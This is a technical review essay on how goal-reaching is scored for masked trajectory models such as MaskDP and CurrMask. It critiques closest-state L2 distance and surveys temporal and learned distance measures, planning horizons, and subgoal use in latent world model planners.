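The same two networks nearly tie at reaching goals but differ widely in *skill prompting*, where the model receives eight time steps from a recording and has to continue the behaviour for a long stretch. Scored by the task's reward, CurrMask averages 75.0, which is 32 percent higher than MaskDP's 56.7. On the four Jaco tasks, CurrMask earns 45 to 52 percent more reward than MaskDP when it continues a prompt, but comes only 2 to 4 percent closer to its goals.

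Percentages of reward and of distance are not directly comparable, so it helps to look at where each model falls among its competitors.

| Model | How it hides data in training | Average distance to goals (lower is better) | Average reward from prompting (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurrMask | Blocks, chosen by the bandit | 8.60 | 75.0 |
| MaskDP | Separate items | 8.71 | 56.7 |
| Mixed | Blocks, chosen evenly at random | 8.73 | 60.7 |
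| Mixed-prog | Blocks, small sizes first | 9.38 | 68.2 |
| Mixed-inv | Blocks, all sizes at first, then only small ones | 9.47 | 55.1 |
| MTM | Separate items and a hidden ending | 10.59 | 63.0 |
| Goal-GPT / GPT | No masks | 12.61 | 65.3 |

The gap between CurrMask and MaskDP is 92 percent of the range between the best and worst masked models on prompting, but about 6 percent on the goal test. The goal test can still separate models, since MTM's distance from its goals is about a fifth greater than MaskDP's. The two tests also rank the models differently, as Mixed-prog and MTM do better than MaskDP at prompting but worse at reaching goals.

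A likely reason is that each test favours models trained on inputs similar to its own. The prompt test gives a continuous run of visible steps followed by a continuous run of masked ones. Masking large blocks during training produces somewhat similar inputs, as does hiding the ending in MTM, but masking items one by one almost never does. The goal test shows a few isolated states with long gaps between them. MaskDP already trains on such inputs whenever its program draws the 95 percent masking ratio, so it had less to gain from block masking. Part of MTM's training hides everything through the end of the trajectory, which leaves less training on filling gaps between two known states.

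This would also explain why blocks alone didn't help. Mixed uses the same 100 masking schemes as CurrMask but picks among them evenly, and its 8.73 is no better than MaskDP's 8.71. Tang and colleagues conclude that CurrMask does better because it adjusts the masks during training, and not only because it uses blocks. They may be right, but their evidence on the goal test is a difference of 0.13 between CurrMask and Mixed, which is again within the error ranges on most tasks.

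Tang and colleagues also trained models that always used blocks of 5, 10, 15 or 20, and the average rewards from prompting were 35.0, 53.3, 66.9 and 73.4. Blocks of 5 were much worse than hiding items separately, so hiding neighbouring items together isn't enough to improve a model. Blocks of 20 came within 2 percent of CurrMask without using a bandit. They report this comparison only for prompting, so it remains open whether a fixed block size of 20 would also match CurrMask at reaching goals.

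The goal test can distinguish a masked model from a poorly matched autoregressive one, and some masking schemes from each other. But its results did not reflect whatever makes CurrMask so much better at continuing a behaviour. Tang and colleagues believe that CurrMask captures long-range structure better. If they are right, a model can improve in this respect with little improvement in goal distance, perhaps because a new goal every 20 steps makes long-range structure less necessary.

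### After CurrMask

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reused this exact test. Other researchers still test whether trajectory models can reach goals, but they set up the problem differently.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *M³PC*, gave a masked trajectory model goals outside the behaviour in its training data, such as a Walker doing the splits. The model's planning horizon was too short to reach these goals from the final posture alone, so they supplied a series of closely spaced subgoals. The model first filled in the states leading to the next subgoal, then used a second pass to fill in the actions connecting them. With a single pass, and only the current state and the goal visible, the body did not reach its goal consistently. MaskDP answers goal queries in a similar way, so its good scores on goals from familiar behaviour may not carry over to unfamiliar postures. Wen and colleagues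 demonstrate the movements but don't report average distances, so their results can't be compared directly with MaskDP's.

More recent tests tend to use one goal and count successes. In *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the goal is a camera image from 25 steps later in the same recording, and the controller has 50 steps to reach it. The main score is the success rate. The protocol excludes episodes that already meet the success criterion at the start. This safeguard does not appear in the published procedures for MaskDP or CurrMask.

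*HorizonFlow* (2026) tests much longer routes, with goals between roughly 30 and 400 steps away at a nominal pace. A plan succeeds if the body comes within 0.5 of its goal at any point in an 800-step run. This test only checks whether the body reaches a single goal, so it can't show whether a model would pass through a series of prescribed states on the way.

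## What does the distance to a goal state measure?

The closest-state distance reduces a whole run to one number per goal. It adds up the errors in posture, velocity and sometimes force at each moment, and keeps only the smallest total. A distance of zero means the body was in exactly the goal state at some point in the run, but a distance of 4 or 13 is much harder to interpret.

### Adding metres to radians per second

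Suppose that a body misses its goal by 0.1 in position and by 5 in the velocity of one joint, and matches every other number in the goal state. Its distance is

$$\sqrt{0.1^2+5^2}=\sqrt{25.01}\approx 5.001 .$$

The position error contributes 0.01 of the 25.01 under the root, or 0.04 percent. Eliminating it would reduce the distance only from 5.001 to 5.000. Reducing the velocity error from 5 to 4.9 would improve the score about a hundred times as much. This weighting could easily be backwards, because a joint's velocity can change by several radians per second within a stride, while a torso 0.1 metres too low may mean that the Walker is about to fall.

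Even the ranking of two models can depend on the units. Suppose model A leaves the body 0.5 metres from its goal position with a joint velocity error of 1 radian per second, and model B leaves it 0.1 metres away with an error of 2 radians per second. A's distance is 1.12 and B's is 2.00, so A ranks higher. If the joint velocity is measured in revolutions per second, the distances become 0.52 and 0.33, and B ranks higher.

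Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove more generally that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that distances in a latent world model's encoding mean anything. Such a model encodes an observation, usually a camera image, as a list of numbers and predicts how actions change the list. A planner uses these predictions to find actions that lead to a goal. If a model predicts perfectly and two goals don't lie on one line with the current state, stretching the encoding along a suitable direction produces another model that also predicts perfectly but reverses which goal is closer.

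The Quadruped's state mixes many kinds of quantity. The documentation of EnvPool, a software package that runs the same tasks, lists 44 numbers for the body's own configuration, 3 for the velocity of its torso, 1 for how upright it is, 6 from inertial sensors and 24 from force and torque sensors. Uprightness runs from −1 to 1, so turning the Quadruped upside down changes that entry by at most 2 and adds at most 4 to the sum of squares. At a distance of 13, which is what MaskDP scores at the first goal on Quadruped walk, the sum of squares is 169. (A Quadruped on its back would differ from its goal in other entries too, of course.)

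Distances also tend to grow with the number of entries in the state. If all $n$ entries are off by the same amount $e$, the distance is $e\sqrt{n}$, so a Quadruped state with 78 entries gives about 2.1 times the distance of a Cheetah state with 17. But MaskDP's distance to the first goal is 20 times larger on Quadruped walk than on Cheetah run backward. The rest of the gap must come from the scale of the entries or the difficulty of the task, and the published scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

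This weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion that MaskDP's advantage is greatest on the Quadruped, the body with the largest state. In their single-goal test, with a separate model for each task, closed-loop MaskDP comes 7.8 closer to the goal than Goal-MLP on Quadruped walk and only 2.5 closer on Walker walk, but those are reductions of 34 and 49 percent. The reduction is 28 percent on Quadruped run, about 40 percent on both Walker stand and Cheetah run backward, and 4 percent on Walker run. On Cheetah run the two models tie. The advantage therefore does not clearly grow with the size of the state.

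Averaging over bodies makes the problem worse. In CurrMask's nine-task average of 8.60, the two Quadruped tasks account for 54 percent of the total and the four robot-arm tasks for 7 percent. Reaching every arm goal exactly would lower the average to 7.99, as would cutting the Quadruped distances by 13 percent.

The average also obscures a difference between Mixed-prog and Mixed-inv, the two training schedules in which Tang and colleagues changed the block sizes in opposite directions. Their averages are nearly equal, at 9.38 and 9.47, but Mixed-prog comes closer to its goals on seven of the nine tasks, all except the two Quadruped tasks. When each distance is divided by MaskDP's on the same task and all tasks count equally, Mixed-prog is 4.6 percent behind MaskDP and Mixed-inv is 9.3 percent behind. CurrMask's lead over MaskDP grows from 1.3 to 2.1 percent under the same weighting.

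### Only the best moment counts

For repetitive movements, the length of the step budget can have an extreme effect on the score. Imagine a body that moves around a circle of radius 1 at constant speed, with 20 steps to a turn. It ignores its goals completely. Its position at step $t$ is

$$s_t=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{20},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{20}\right).$$

Now give it a goal three quarters of a turn ahead. The body does the same thing whatever the budget, but its score changes:

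| Step budget | Closest-state distance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 0.91 |
| 14 | 0.31 |
| 15 or more | 0 |

Once the budget covers a full turn, the body has passed through 20 evenly spaced positions and scores a distance of zero for a goal at any of them. For a goal halfway between two positions, the distance is only 0.16, which is due to the size of the steps. The body could therefore get a perfect score on a long list of goals, in any order, without using any of them.

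Adding velocity to the state doesn't help, because the body has the same velocity every time it passes a given point. Velocity would only help detect a goal taken from a body that circled the other way. With speed measured in radii per step, the distance to such a goal never falls below 0.63.

A steady gait also loops through the same states if the state leaves out horizontal position, so a controller that kept running without being given the goal could come close to many goals taken from the middle of a run. Its distance to those goals is easy to measure and would be a useful baseline for the goal test. Neither the MaskDP paper nor the CurrMask paper reports such a baseline, since every model in their goal tests receives the goals.

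Giving a trajectory full credit for passing through a goal is mostly harmless when the goal is a full state, which includes velocities. A Walker that runs through a standing posture has the wrong velocities, so it doesn't match a standing goal. Giving full credit matters more when the goal is a single camera image, which shows where things are but not how fast they are moving.

### Near in distance, far in steps

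Two states can have almost identical values and still be many steps apart, the simplest case being two points on opposite sides of a wall. Similarly, a Walker that leans slightly too far forward to recover its balance may have to fall and get up again before it can return to the posture it had a moment earlier.

The *temporal distance* from a state $s$ to a goal $g$ is the fewest steps in which any sequence of actions can take the body from one to the other:

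$$d^*(s,g)=\min\{T:\text{some sequence of } T \text{ actions leads from } s \text{ to } g\},$$

with $d^*(s,g)=\infty$ if no sequence does. It has most of the properties of an ordinary distance. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $s$ and $g$ are the same state. It also obeys the triangle inequality, $d^*(s,g)\le d^*(s,w)+d^*(w,g)$, because the body can always take the shortest route to a waypoint $w$ and then the shortest route from there to the goal. The missing property is symmetry. As Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, point out, climbing a mountain is harder than sliding back down. Mathematicians call a distance with all of these properties except symmetry a *quasimetric*.

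L2 distance is symmetric, so it can't represent temporal distance wherever going and returning take different numbers of steps. The proof is short. Suppose that some symmetric distance $D$ equalled $d^*$ for every pair of states. Then

$$d^*(s,g)=D(s,g)=D(g,s)=d^*(g,s),$$

which contradicts the assumption that the two directions differ. Stretching or compressing $D$ afterwards doesn't help, since both directions still get the same value. Neither does a cleverer encoding $E$ of the states, because $\lVert E(s)-E(g)\rVert$ is symmetric whatever $E$ is.

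If going from $s$ to $g$ takes $a$ steps and returning takes $b$, a single number used for both distances is wrong by at least $|a-b|/2$ in one of the directions. For a Walker that can fall into a posture in 10 steps but needs 50 to get back up, the error is at least 20 steps. Sommer and Schilling use the extreme case, in which one action leads from $s$ to $g$ and nothing leads back, so the two temporal distances are 1 and infinity.

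The definition of $d^*$ assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, as it does in the Walker's simulator. When results are random, the number of steps to a goal varies from run to run, and its average can be useless. For example, if an action reaches the goal in one step half of the time and otherwise drops the body into a pit with no way out, the average number of steps is infinite.

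Myers and colleagues therefore define a distance from probabilities. They pick a random future time, with each later step $\gamma$ times as likely as the one before, and write $p^\pi(g\mid s)$ for the probability that a body starting in $s$ and following policy $\pi$ is in state $g$ at that time. Their successor distance is

$$d_{SD}(s,g)=\min_\pi \log\frac{p^\pi(g\mid g)}{p^\pi(g\mid s)},$$

and they prove that it satisfies the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random. If nothing is random and the body can remain at the goal, it is proportional to the number of steps. In the example with the pit, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a body that stays at the goal once it arrives, the distance equals that of a goal 70 steps away in a world without chance. One step is the actual journey, and the other 69 are the price of a 50 percent risk of never arriving.

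For a Walker, computing $d^*$ requires finding the fastest way from one posture to another, which is a hard problem. The goal test provides only an upper limit on this distance. If the recorded body took 40 steps to reach a goal, the temporal distance is at most 40, but a more direct route might take 15.

### Does a body on its way to a goal get steadily closer?

If distance to the goal measured progress, each step along a good route would reduce it. Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*, using first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. V-JEPA 2.1, a network trained on unlabeled video, encoded each short clip of an action as a list of numbers. For each horizon (the number of actions in a sequence, including the first and last), they counted how many of 2,000 recorded sequences moved steadily closer to the final clip in the encoded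 space.

| Horizon | Actions between start and goal | Sequences that move steadily closer | Expected if the order were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 51% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 19% | 17% |
| 6 | 4 | 6% | 4% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the chance that $h$ distances in random order are in decreasing order. This chance is $1/h!$, where $h$ is the number of actions between the start and the goal. The measured shares are very close to it. At horizon 8, random order would produce about 2.8 decreasing sequences in 2,000, and Jun and colleagues found three.

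This changes how to interpret the fall from 100 percent to 0.1 percent. The paper doesn't state whether the starting clip counts in the comparison, but the figures fit best if it doesn't. In that case the 100 percent at horizon 3 is automatic, because there is only one middle action and nothing to compare it with. Most of the later fall occurs because each added action makes the criterion harder to meet. The worrying result is the 51 percent at horizon 4, which means that the later of the two middle actions is hardly more likely than the earlier one to be closer to the goal.

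The encoding mostly reflects the scene. Two clips from distant parts of one recording are closer on average (0.205) than two clips of the same action from different recordings (0.256). So when a cook walks to the fridge and back to the counter, the distance to the goal may rise and then fall, even though the walk was necessary.

The measurement uses L1 distance, which adds absolute differences instead of squares, and compares encoded video instead of a body's state, so the percentages don't apply to the Walker, but the general problem might. The circling body moves towards and away from a goal pose on every turn, even when it is exactly on schedule. This affects a planner guided by the distance, which can go wrong even with perfect predictions, more than a score that depends only on the nearest state.

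For a score, it matters more whether a body at distance 4 is nearer to success than one at distance 8. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in TwoRoom, a task in which a point must pass through a doorway between two rooms. They placed the point at every position on a fine grid, encoded the images with a latent world model called LeWorldModel, and compared each encoding's L2 distance to a goal with the length of the shortest walkable path.

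For one goal, L2 distance put positions within 12 pixels of the goal in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Over all positions, the correlation was −0.17. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar limit in one published world model, where distance stops distinguishing states beyond about 80 units and the ordering reverses beyond 120, although the encoding captures position almost perfectly.

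L2 distance may therefore be reliable when it is small and nearly meaningless when it is large, and nobody has established where it stops being reliable for the goal test. On Quadruped walk, MaskDP ends up about 13 from the first goal and Goal-MLP about 22. If both distances are outside the reliable range, MaskDP's Quadruped may not be any fewer steps from the goal than Goal-MLP's.

### What could replace it?

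The simplest replacement is a success rate. It can use a separate tolerance for each quantity, so the program doesn't have to add metres to radians per second. But a success rate gives no partial credit. With a tolerance of 1, a body that misses by 1.1 and a body that misses by 9 both count as failures. Somebody has to choose the tolerance. Success rates are also noisy in small tests. With 100 runs and a true rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points.

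A normalised distance keeps the partial credit and deals with the units. The usual method divides each entry's error by that entry's standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in the recordings:

$$d_{\text{norm}}(s,g)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s_j-g_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}.$$

If positions vary by 0.5 and joint velocities by 5, dividing each error by its entry's variation turns the errors of 0.1 and 5 into 0.2 and 1, and position's share of the squared distance rises from 0.04 percent to almost 4 percent. But the scale then depends on the recordings. Velocities vary little when a Walker stands, so the same velocity error counts for more in Walker stand than in Walker run. If an entry hardly ever changes, its divisor is tiny, and trivial errors in it can dominate the result. The Quadruped's 24 force and torque readings still outweigh its single number for uprightness. Dividing the distance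 to the goal by the distance between the start and the goal would make different bodies easier to compare, but when the start and goal are close together, even small errors give very large values.

Neither of these measures accounts for walls or balance. To do so, a measure has to reflect which states the body can reach from a given state. Researchers have mostly developed such measures to guide planning with latent world models, so the evidence for them is that planners succeed more often when using them. Using them to score a finished run would be a new application.

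Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, train a network to estimate whether a body can get from one state to another within a budget of $h$ steps. The ideal answer is 1 if $d^*(s,g)\le h$ and 0 otherwise. Since $d^*$ is unknown, their method, RC-aux, takes its labels from recordings. If one state follows another by 12 steps, the pair is labelled reachable with a budget of 20 and unreachable with a budget of 8. Without the unreachable labels for pairs like this, the network could ignore the budget and get every answer right by recognising whether two states come from the same recording.

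With RC-aux, LeWorldModel succeeded 83.6 percent of the time on Wall, a navigation task with an obstacle, compared with 52.8 percent for a version given extra ordinary training. RC-aux also raised success rates on three other tasks by 3 to 9 percentage points and made almost no difference on the fifth. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) reports that, with a budget of 50 actions, planning succeeded 1.7 percent of the time using raw distance and 97.5 percent using a learned measure. Shuffling the time labels reduced success to zero, so the gain came from the information about time rather than the additional network.

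These labels can be too high because a recording shows only one route, which may not be the shortest. If the body could get from one state to another in 8 steps but the only recorded route took 12, the label is 12. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general trade-off in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*. Methods that learn from recorded time gaps tend to estimate how long the recorded policy takes. Methods that piece together shorter routes can estimate the fewest steps, but their errors compound over long distances because each estimate builds on earlier ones.

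Sommer and Schilling take the second approach, with a network that is a quasimetric by design. It turns the encoded state $z$ and goal $z_g$ into two sets of features, $u$ and $v$, and computes

$$V(z,z_g)=\lVert u(z)-u(z_g)\rVert_2+\max_j\,\max\bigl(0,\ v_j(z_g)-v_j(z)\bigr).$$

The first term is the same in both directions. The second applies only where a feature has to increase. If one of the $v$ features were height, going up would add to the distance but coming down would not. On TwoRoom tasks with goals 100 steps away, replacing L2 distance with this learned measure raised a standard planner's success rate from 13 to 73 percent on LeWorldModel. On another world model, PLDM, the rate went from 52 to 49 percent, so a learned measure does not always help.

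If a learned distance measure used for scoring is trained on the same recordings as the model under test, both may be wrong about the same states. Retraining the measure can also change every score, so results aren't comparable between papers that use separately trained versions.

You et al. measure distance without training a new network. They propose that real states lie on a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible lists of numbers, and that distance should be measured along this surface, as road distance is measured around a mountain instead of through it. They encode a sample of the training images and link two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The distance between a predicted state and a goal is the length of the shortest path through these links, except that very close pairs keep their ordinary L2 distance.

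On the most distant goals in TwoRoom, this change raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 27 to 95 percent. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the rate rose from 81 to 100 percent. On two harder manipulation tasks, it rose by 15 and 16 percentage points.

Distance along the manifold requires recordings that densely cover the relevant states, and it is measured in units of length rather than steps. It also depends on close neighbours being reachable from each other. In a graph of raw positions, a link could connect two points on opposite sides of a thin wall. The measure can account for a detour through a doorway, but it is symmetric because every link works in both directions, so it gives falling over and getting up the same length.

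### The case for L2

L2 distance needs no tolerance and no training. Anyone with the list of visited states can compute it in a line of code and get the same value years later. It gives partial credit, so it can show that a model has improved from very poor to mediocre while its success rate is still zero. A distance of zero means an exact match with the goal state, whatever the units.

The distance's faults matter less in some comparisons than in others. Models tested on one task with the same goals and budget are scored with the same weighting. MaskDP's 40 percent lead over Goal-MLP in the single-goal test on Walker stand would probably remain under a different weighting, but a 1 percent gap in an average over three bodies might disappear. Comparisons between bodies are the least reliable, because the units and the number of entries change along with the task.

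Part of the problem would be easy to fix. The program already has every state of the run, so it could report separate errors for positions, velocities and forces, and give both the smallest distance to the goal and the distance at the step when the goal was due.

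## How far ahead must the model plan when intermediate goals are given?

Intermediate goals shorten the plan the model needs in the multi-goal test. Tang and colleagues give CurrMask goals at steps 20, 40, 60 and 80, so an agent that reaches each goal on time is never more than 20 steps from the next one, even though the last goal is 80 steps from the start.

In the MaskDP test of Liu and colleagues, the goals are usually even closer together. The program draws five offsets from the 48 whole numbers between 12 and 59. If all five differ, the $i$-th goal falls on average at step

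$$11+\frac{49\,i}{6},$$

which gives steps 19, 27, 36, 44 and 52. The average gap between neighbouring goals is therefore about 8 steps, and the longest stretch is usually the first, from the start to the first goal. Longer gaps do occur. The first goal is more than 20 steps away in about a third of draws, and in just under a quarter there are more than 20 steps between two neighbouring goals.

### Why a full-state goal splits the task

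The best way to reach the next goal does not depend on later goals if each goal is a complete state, the body reaches each one exactly and on time, and the next state depends only on the present state and action.

To see why, write $T_i$ for the offset of goal $g_i$, with $T_0=0$ and $g_0=s_0$. Let $A_i$ be the set of action sequences that take the body from $g_{i-1}$ to $g_i$ in exactly $T_i-T_{i-1}$ steps. Any sequence in $A_1$ can be followed by any sequence in $A_2$, because every sequence in $A_1$ ends in $g_1$, and what happens after that doesn't depend on how the body got there.

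The same is true if some routes are better than others. If $C_i$ is the effort that the body spends between $g_{i-1}$ and $g_i$, the least total effort is

$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{K} C_i=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ \min_{A_i} C_i ,$$

so a model can minimise each part separately. An 80-step test with four goals is then four 20-step tests in a row. Adding another 100 goals at the same spacing would extend the run to step 2,080 without requiring a longer plan.

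### When later goals do matter

The argument fails if a goal leaves out part of the state. Take a cart on a straight track, with position $x$ and velocity $v$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t,\qquad |a_t|\le 1.$$

The cart starts at rest at position 0, and its first goal is to be at position 3 at step 4. It can arrive there with any velocity from −0.5 to 3. Four steps later, it can be anywhere within 6 of position $3+4v$, where $v$ is its velocity at step 4. If the second goal is position 15 at step 8, the cart must pass the first goal with a velocity of at least 1.5. If the second goal is position −3, it must reach the first with a velocity of 0 or less. To do that, its first action must be at least 0.5, because it has to speed up early to have time to brake. So the second goal affects the first action, eight steps in advance. If the first goal had specified a velocity as well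 as a position, the second goal would not have affected the first action.

This is a minor problem for MaskDP and CurrMask, whose goal states include velocities. The standard Walker state omits horizontal position, but on flat ground that doesn't affect how the Walker moves next. The problem is more serious when the goal is a single camera image.

Later goals also matter when a model misses the current one, which these models often do. Two postures can be equally far from the first goal but differ greatly as starting points for the second, for example because one leans forwards and the other backwards. A model that receives both goals can aim for the posture that makes the second easier to reach, which may partly explain why MaskDP scores better when it receives all its goals at once.

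Flexible timing has a similar effect. The closest-state distance allows some flexibility in timing and order, so a model could use fewer steps on an easy goal and more on a hard one, or look for the best order to visit them in. Either would require considering several goals at once. However, the input puts each goal at a fixed step, and the model was trained only on states in their recorded places, so it has had little opportunity to learn to trade time between goals.

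Training also limits how far ahead either model could have learned to plan. Both models trained on 64-step segments, which can include a 20-step gap but not an 80-step one, so none of CurrMask's training examples linked an action to a state 80 steps later.

Neither paper tests its model on a distant goal without intermediate goals. The best evidence on what intermediate goals contribute comes from latent world models.

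### Planning without nearby goals

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how far away a target can be before a planner stops identifying good actions. The tests used sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, thirteen of which appeared in the training data. Each world model combined an existing image or video encoder, left unchanged, with a predictor trained on the arm's movements.

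Their first test doesn't involve controlling the arm. At some point in an expert demonstration, they take the expert's next five control steps and 100 random alternatives. (One control step covers two actions in the simulator.) For each candidate, the model predicts the next $K=5$ encoded states, $\hat z_{t+1},\dots,\hat z_{t+5}$. The score is the smallest cosine distance between any of these and the encoded observation $L$ steps later in the demonstration:

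$$J_L=\min_{1\le k\le K}\left[1-\cos\left(\hat z_{t+k},\,z_{t+L}\right)\right].$$

Cosine distance is small when two encodings point in nearly the same direction. Like the closest-state distance, this score uses only the closest state, but from a predicted run instead of a real one. Alrasheed and colleagues call the ranking reliable at a given $L$ if, on average, at most 10 percent of the random sequences score better than the expert's.

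By this standard, the models were reliable for targets five to ten steps ahead, depending on the encoder, whereas the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish a task. These limits are approximate because only distances of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps were tested, so an encoder that passed at 10 and failed at 20 could have a true limit of 15. They are also averages over four tasks, and on six of the sixteen individual tasks the ranking was still reliable at 20 steps. In 2,958 recordings from a real robot arm, the limits ranged from zero to five steps, though that robot's steps are not the same length.

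A predictor with 81 times as many parameters made better predictions but had the same range. Training the predictor to make five predictions in a row, instead of one, extended the range from five steps to ten for the encoder V-JEPA 2.1, but training on up to twenty in a row did not extend it further. Predicting as far as the target ($K = L$) did help, and the ranking was then reliable at 20 steps, the longest distance in that comparison.

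Then Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome perfectly. The planner still looked five steps ahead, and it scored each candidate plan by the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. It completed 92 percent of episodes when the target was five steps ahead, but 41 percent when the target was twenty steps ahead. The learned model completed 40 percent at twenty steps, so better prediction would have made almost no difference at that distance.

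They also used the learned model to control the arm in 20 episodes of each task. At each step, the planner searched for a sequence of actions whose predicted states came close to the target.

| Target | Steps predicted | New observations while acting | Computation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the finished task | 5 | No | 1× | 23% |
| Image of the finished task | 5 | Yes | 1× | 30% |
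| Image of the finished task | 30 | No | 6× | 36% |
| Image of the finished task | 30 | Yes | 1× | 47% |
| Image of the finished task | 30 | Yes | 6× | 52% |
| Expert subgoals, five steps ahead | 5 | Yes | 1× | 76% |

Nearby subgoals helped most. They turned 146 of the 320 episodes from failures into successes and caused no new failures. The arm still needed a model of its own movements to use them. In an earlier comparison, the same planner with the same subgoals but an untrained predictor succeeded in 0.8 percent of episodes.

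The subgoals came from an expert run of the same episode, so they revealed much of the solution. The multi-goal test helps MaskDP and CurrMask in the same way, since it takes every goal from a recorded run that began in the same state. The percentages don't apply to that test, because a control step of a robot arm has little in common with a Walker's step. The cause of failure may not apply either. The planner failed because it compared short predictions with a goal further away than they extended, whereas a masked trajectory model fills in a sequence that already extends to the goal. MaskDP might handle a single distant goal better than these planners do, but its published scores can't show whether it does.

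### When the right route leads away from the goal

It may seem odd that a planner with perfect predictions fails more than half the time. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that such a planner can even stay still forever while a route to the goal lies open. In their example, a point moves along the curve $(s, s^2)$ towards a goal at $(2, 4)$. Each action increases $s$ by anything from 0 to 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead. The squared distance to the goal is

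$$D(s)=(s-2)^2+(s^2-4)^2 .$$

The table follows a point that starts at $s=-1.5$ and always moves as fast as it can.

| Steps taken | $s$ | Squared distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 15.3 |
| 5 | −0.875 | 18.7 |
| 10 | −0.25 | 20.6 |
| 15 | 0.375 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 25 | 1.625 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 2 | 0 |

Every move within the first five steps takes the point further from the goal, so the planner leaves the point where it is, and does the same at the next decision because nothing has changed. It would have to look 17 steps ahead to find a position closer to the goal than the starting point. If it instead aims for the positions in the table one after another, looking five steps ahead is enough.

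This pattern also occurs in practice. Liu, Fang and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on PushT, a task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into a set position. They normalised the physical error by the task's tolerances and counted a run as including a detour if the error rose clearly above an earlier low. When the planner aimed for nearby targets, it succeeded in 89 of 128 episodes, all of which included a detour. When it aimed straight for the final goal, it failed in 125 episodes, and in 100 of those it was hardly moving by the end.

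Alrasheed and colleagues describe a second problem. In their demonstrations, the distance to the target fell almost steadily. But when the target lay beyond the predicted steps, good and bad candidates received similar scores, because a short sequence of actions doesn't change the distance to a remote target much.

### How quickly success falls with distance

Several groups have measured how LeWorldModel's success rate on PushT depends on the goal offset. *Beyond the Next Step* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four offsets, and Liu, Fang and colleagues quote Caselli and colleagues' results for three. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) tested two, using the last part of each recording, where the block reaches its final position.

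| Goal offset | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 90% | 46% | 12% | 8% |
| Caselli and colleagues | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% | – |
| Masip and colleagues | 94.5% | – | 3.5% | – |

This decline is much steeper than it would be if a long task were a series of short ones. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time over 25 steps should succeed about 73 percent of the time ($0.9^3$) over 75 steps, if it could treat the 75 steps as three separate tasks with independent outcomes. Du and colleagues measured 12 percent. They allowed only 50 steps however far away the goal was, which made the longer offsets harder than necessary. But this can't be the main cause of the decline, since Masip and colleagues allowed 150 steps for a goal 75 steps away and measured only 3.5 percent.

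Some tasks don't show such a collapse. Du and colleagues report that LeWorldModel's success rate on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, falls from 74 percent at 25 steps to 44 percent at 50, then stays about the same up to 100. On TwoRoom, it falls from 88 percent to 36 percent.

Two recent methods slow the decline without subgoals. Du and colleagues train one network to predict the result of several actions in a single jump, so a long prediction has fewer steps at which errors can build up. With goals 100 steps away, this raised success on TwoRoom from 36 to 68 percent, on Cube from 42 to 50 and on PushT from 8 to 12. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best of several planning schedules at each offset. The planner still looks only 25 steps ahead, far short of a goal at step 100, which may be why success on PushT hardly improved.

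*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the actions that the planner searches. An ordinary planner starts with random actions, which for a four-legged body means unrelated twitches in eight joints. The world model learned from recordings of coordinated movements, so its predictions for twitches are unreliable. Skill-JEPA learns to represent short action sequences as compact codes, and the planner searches over those codes. Even a random code, combined with the current state, produces a movement like those in the recordings.

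Averaged over four tasks and three world models, success with ordinary actions fell from 87 percent at 20 steps to 42 percent at 80. With learned codes, it fell from 92 to 62 percent. In AntMaze, where a four-legged body walks through a maze, learned codes raised success on goals two maze cells away from 0.4 to 38 percent. Because the planner looks no further ahead with learned codes, some of what looks like a limit on planning distance can be a failure to consider sensible actions. Learned codes close only part of the gap, though, since four independent 20-step tasks with a 92 percent success rate would give about 72 percent at 80 steps, compared with the observed 62.

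### Where the subgoals come from

A model that had to find its own subgoals would do more of the planning itself. Masip and colleagues' FF-JEPA comes closest to this. It adds a second network to LeWorldModel. From the encoded current state, this network predicts an encoded state 25 steps later. The ordinary planner searches for actions that lead there, and after 25 steps the second network predicts a new subgoal. The second network never receives a picture of the final goal, but it was trained only on successful demonstrations, so the states it predicts tend to lead to success.

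For PushT goals 75 steps away, adding subgoals raised the success rate from 3.5 to 91.8 percent. FF-JEPA succeeds 96.1 percent of the time over 25 steps, so it would complete three independent 25-step tasks 88.7 percent of the time. With subgoals, the long task therefore behaves like a series of short ones. From random starting positions, FF-JEPA succeeded 82.4 percent of the time and LeWorldModel never did, but LeWorldModel's goal was a final image from an unrelated episode.

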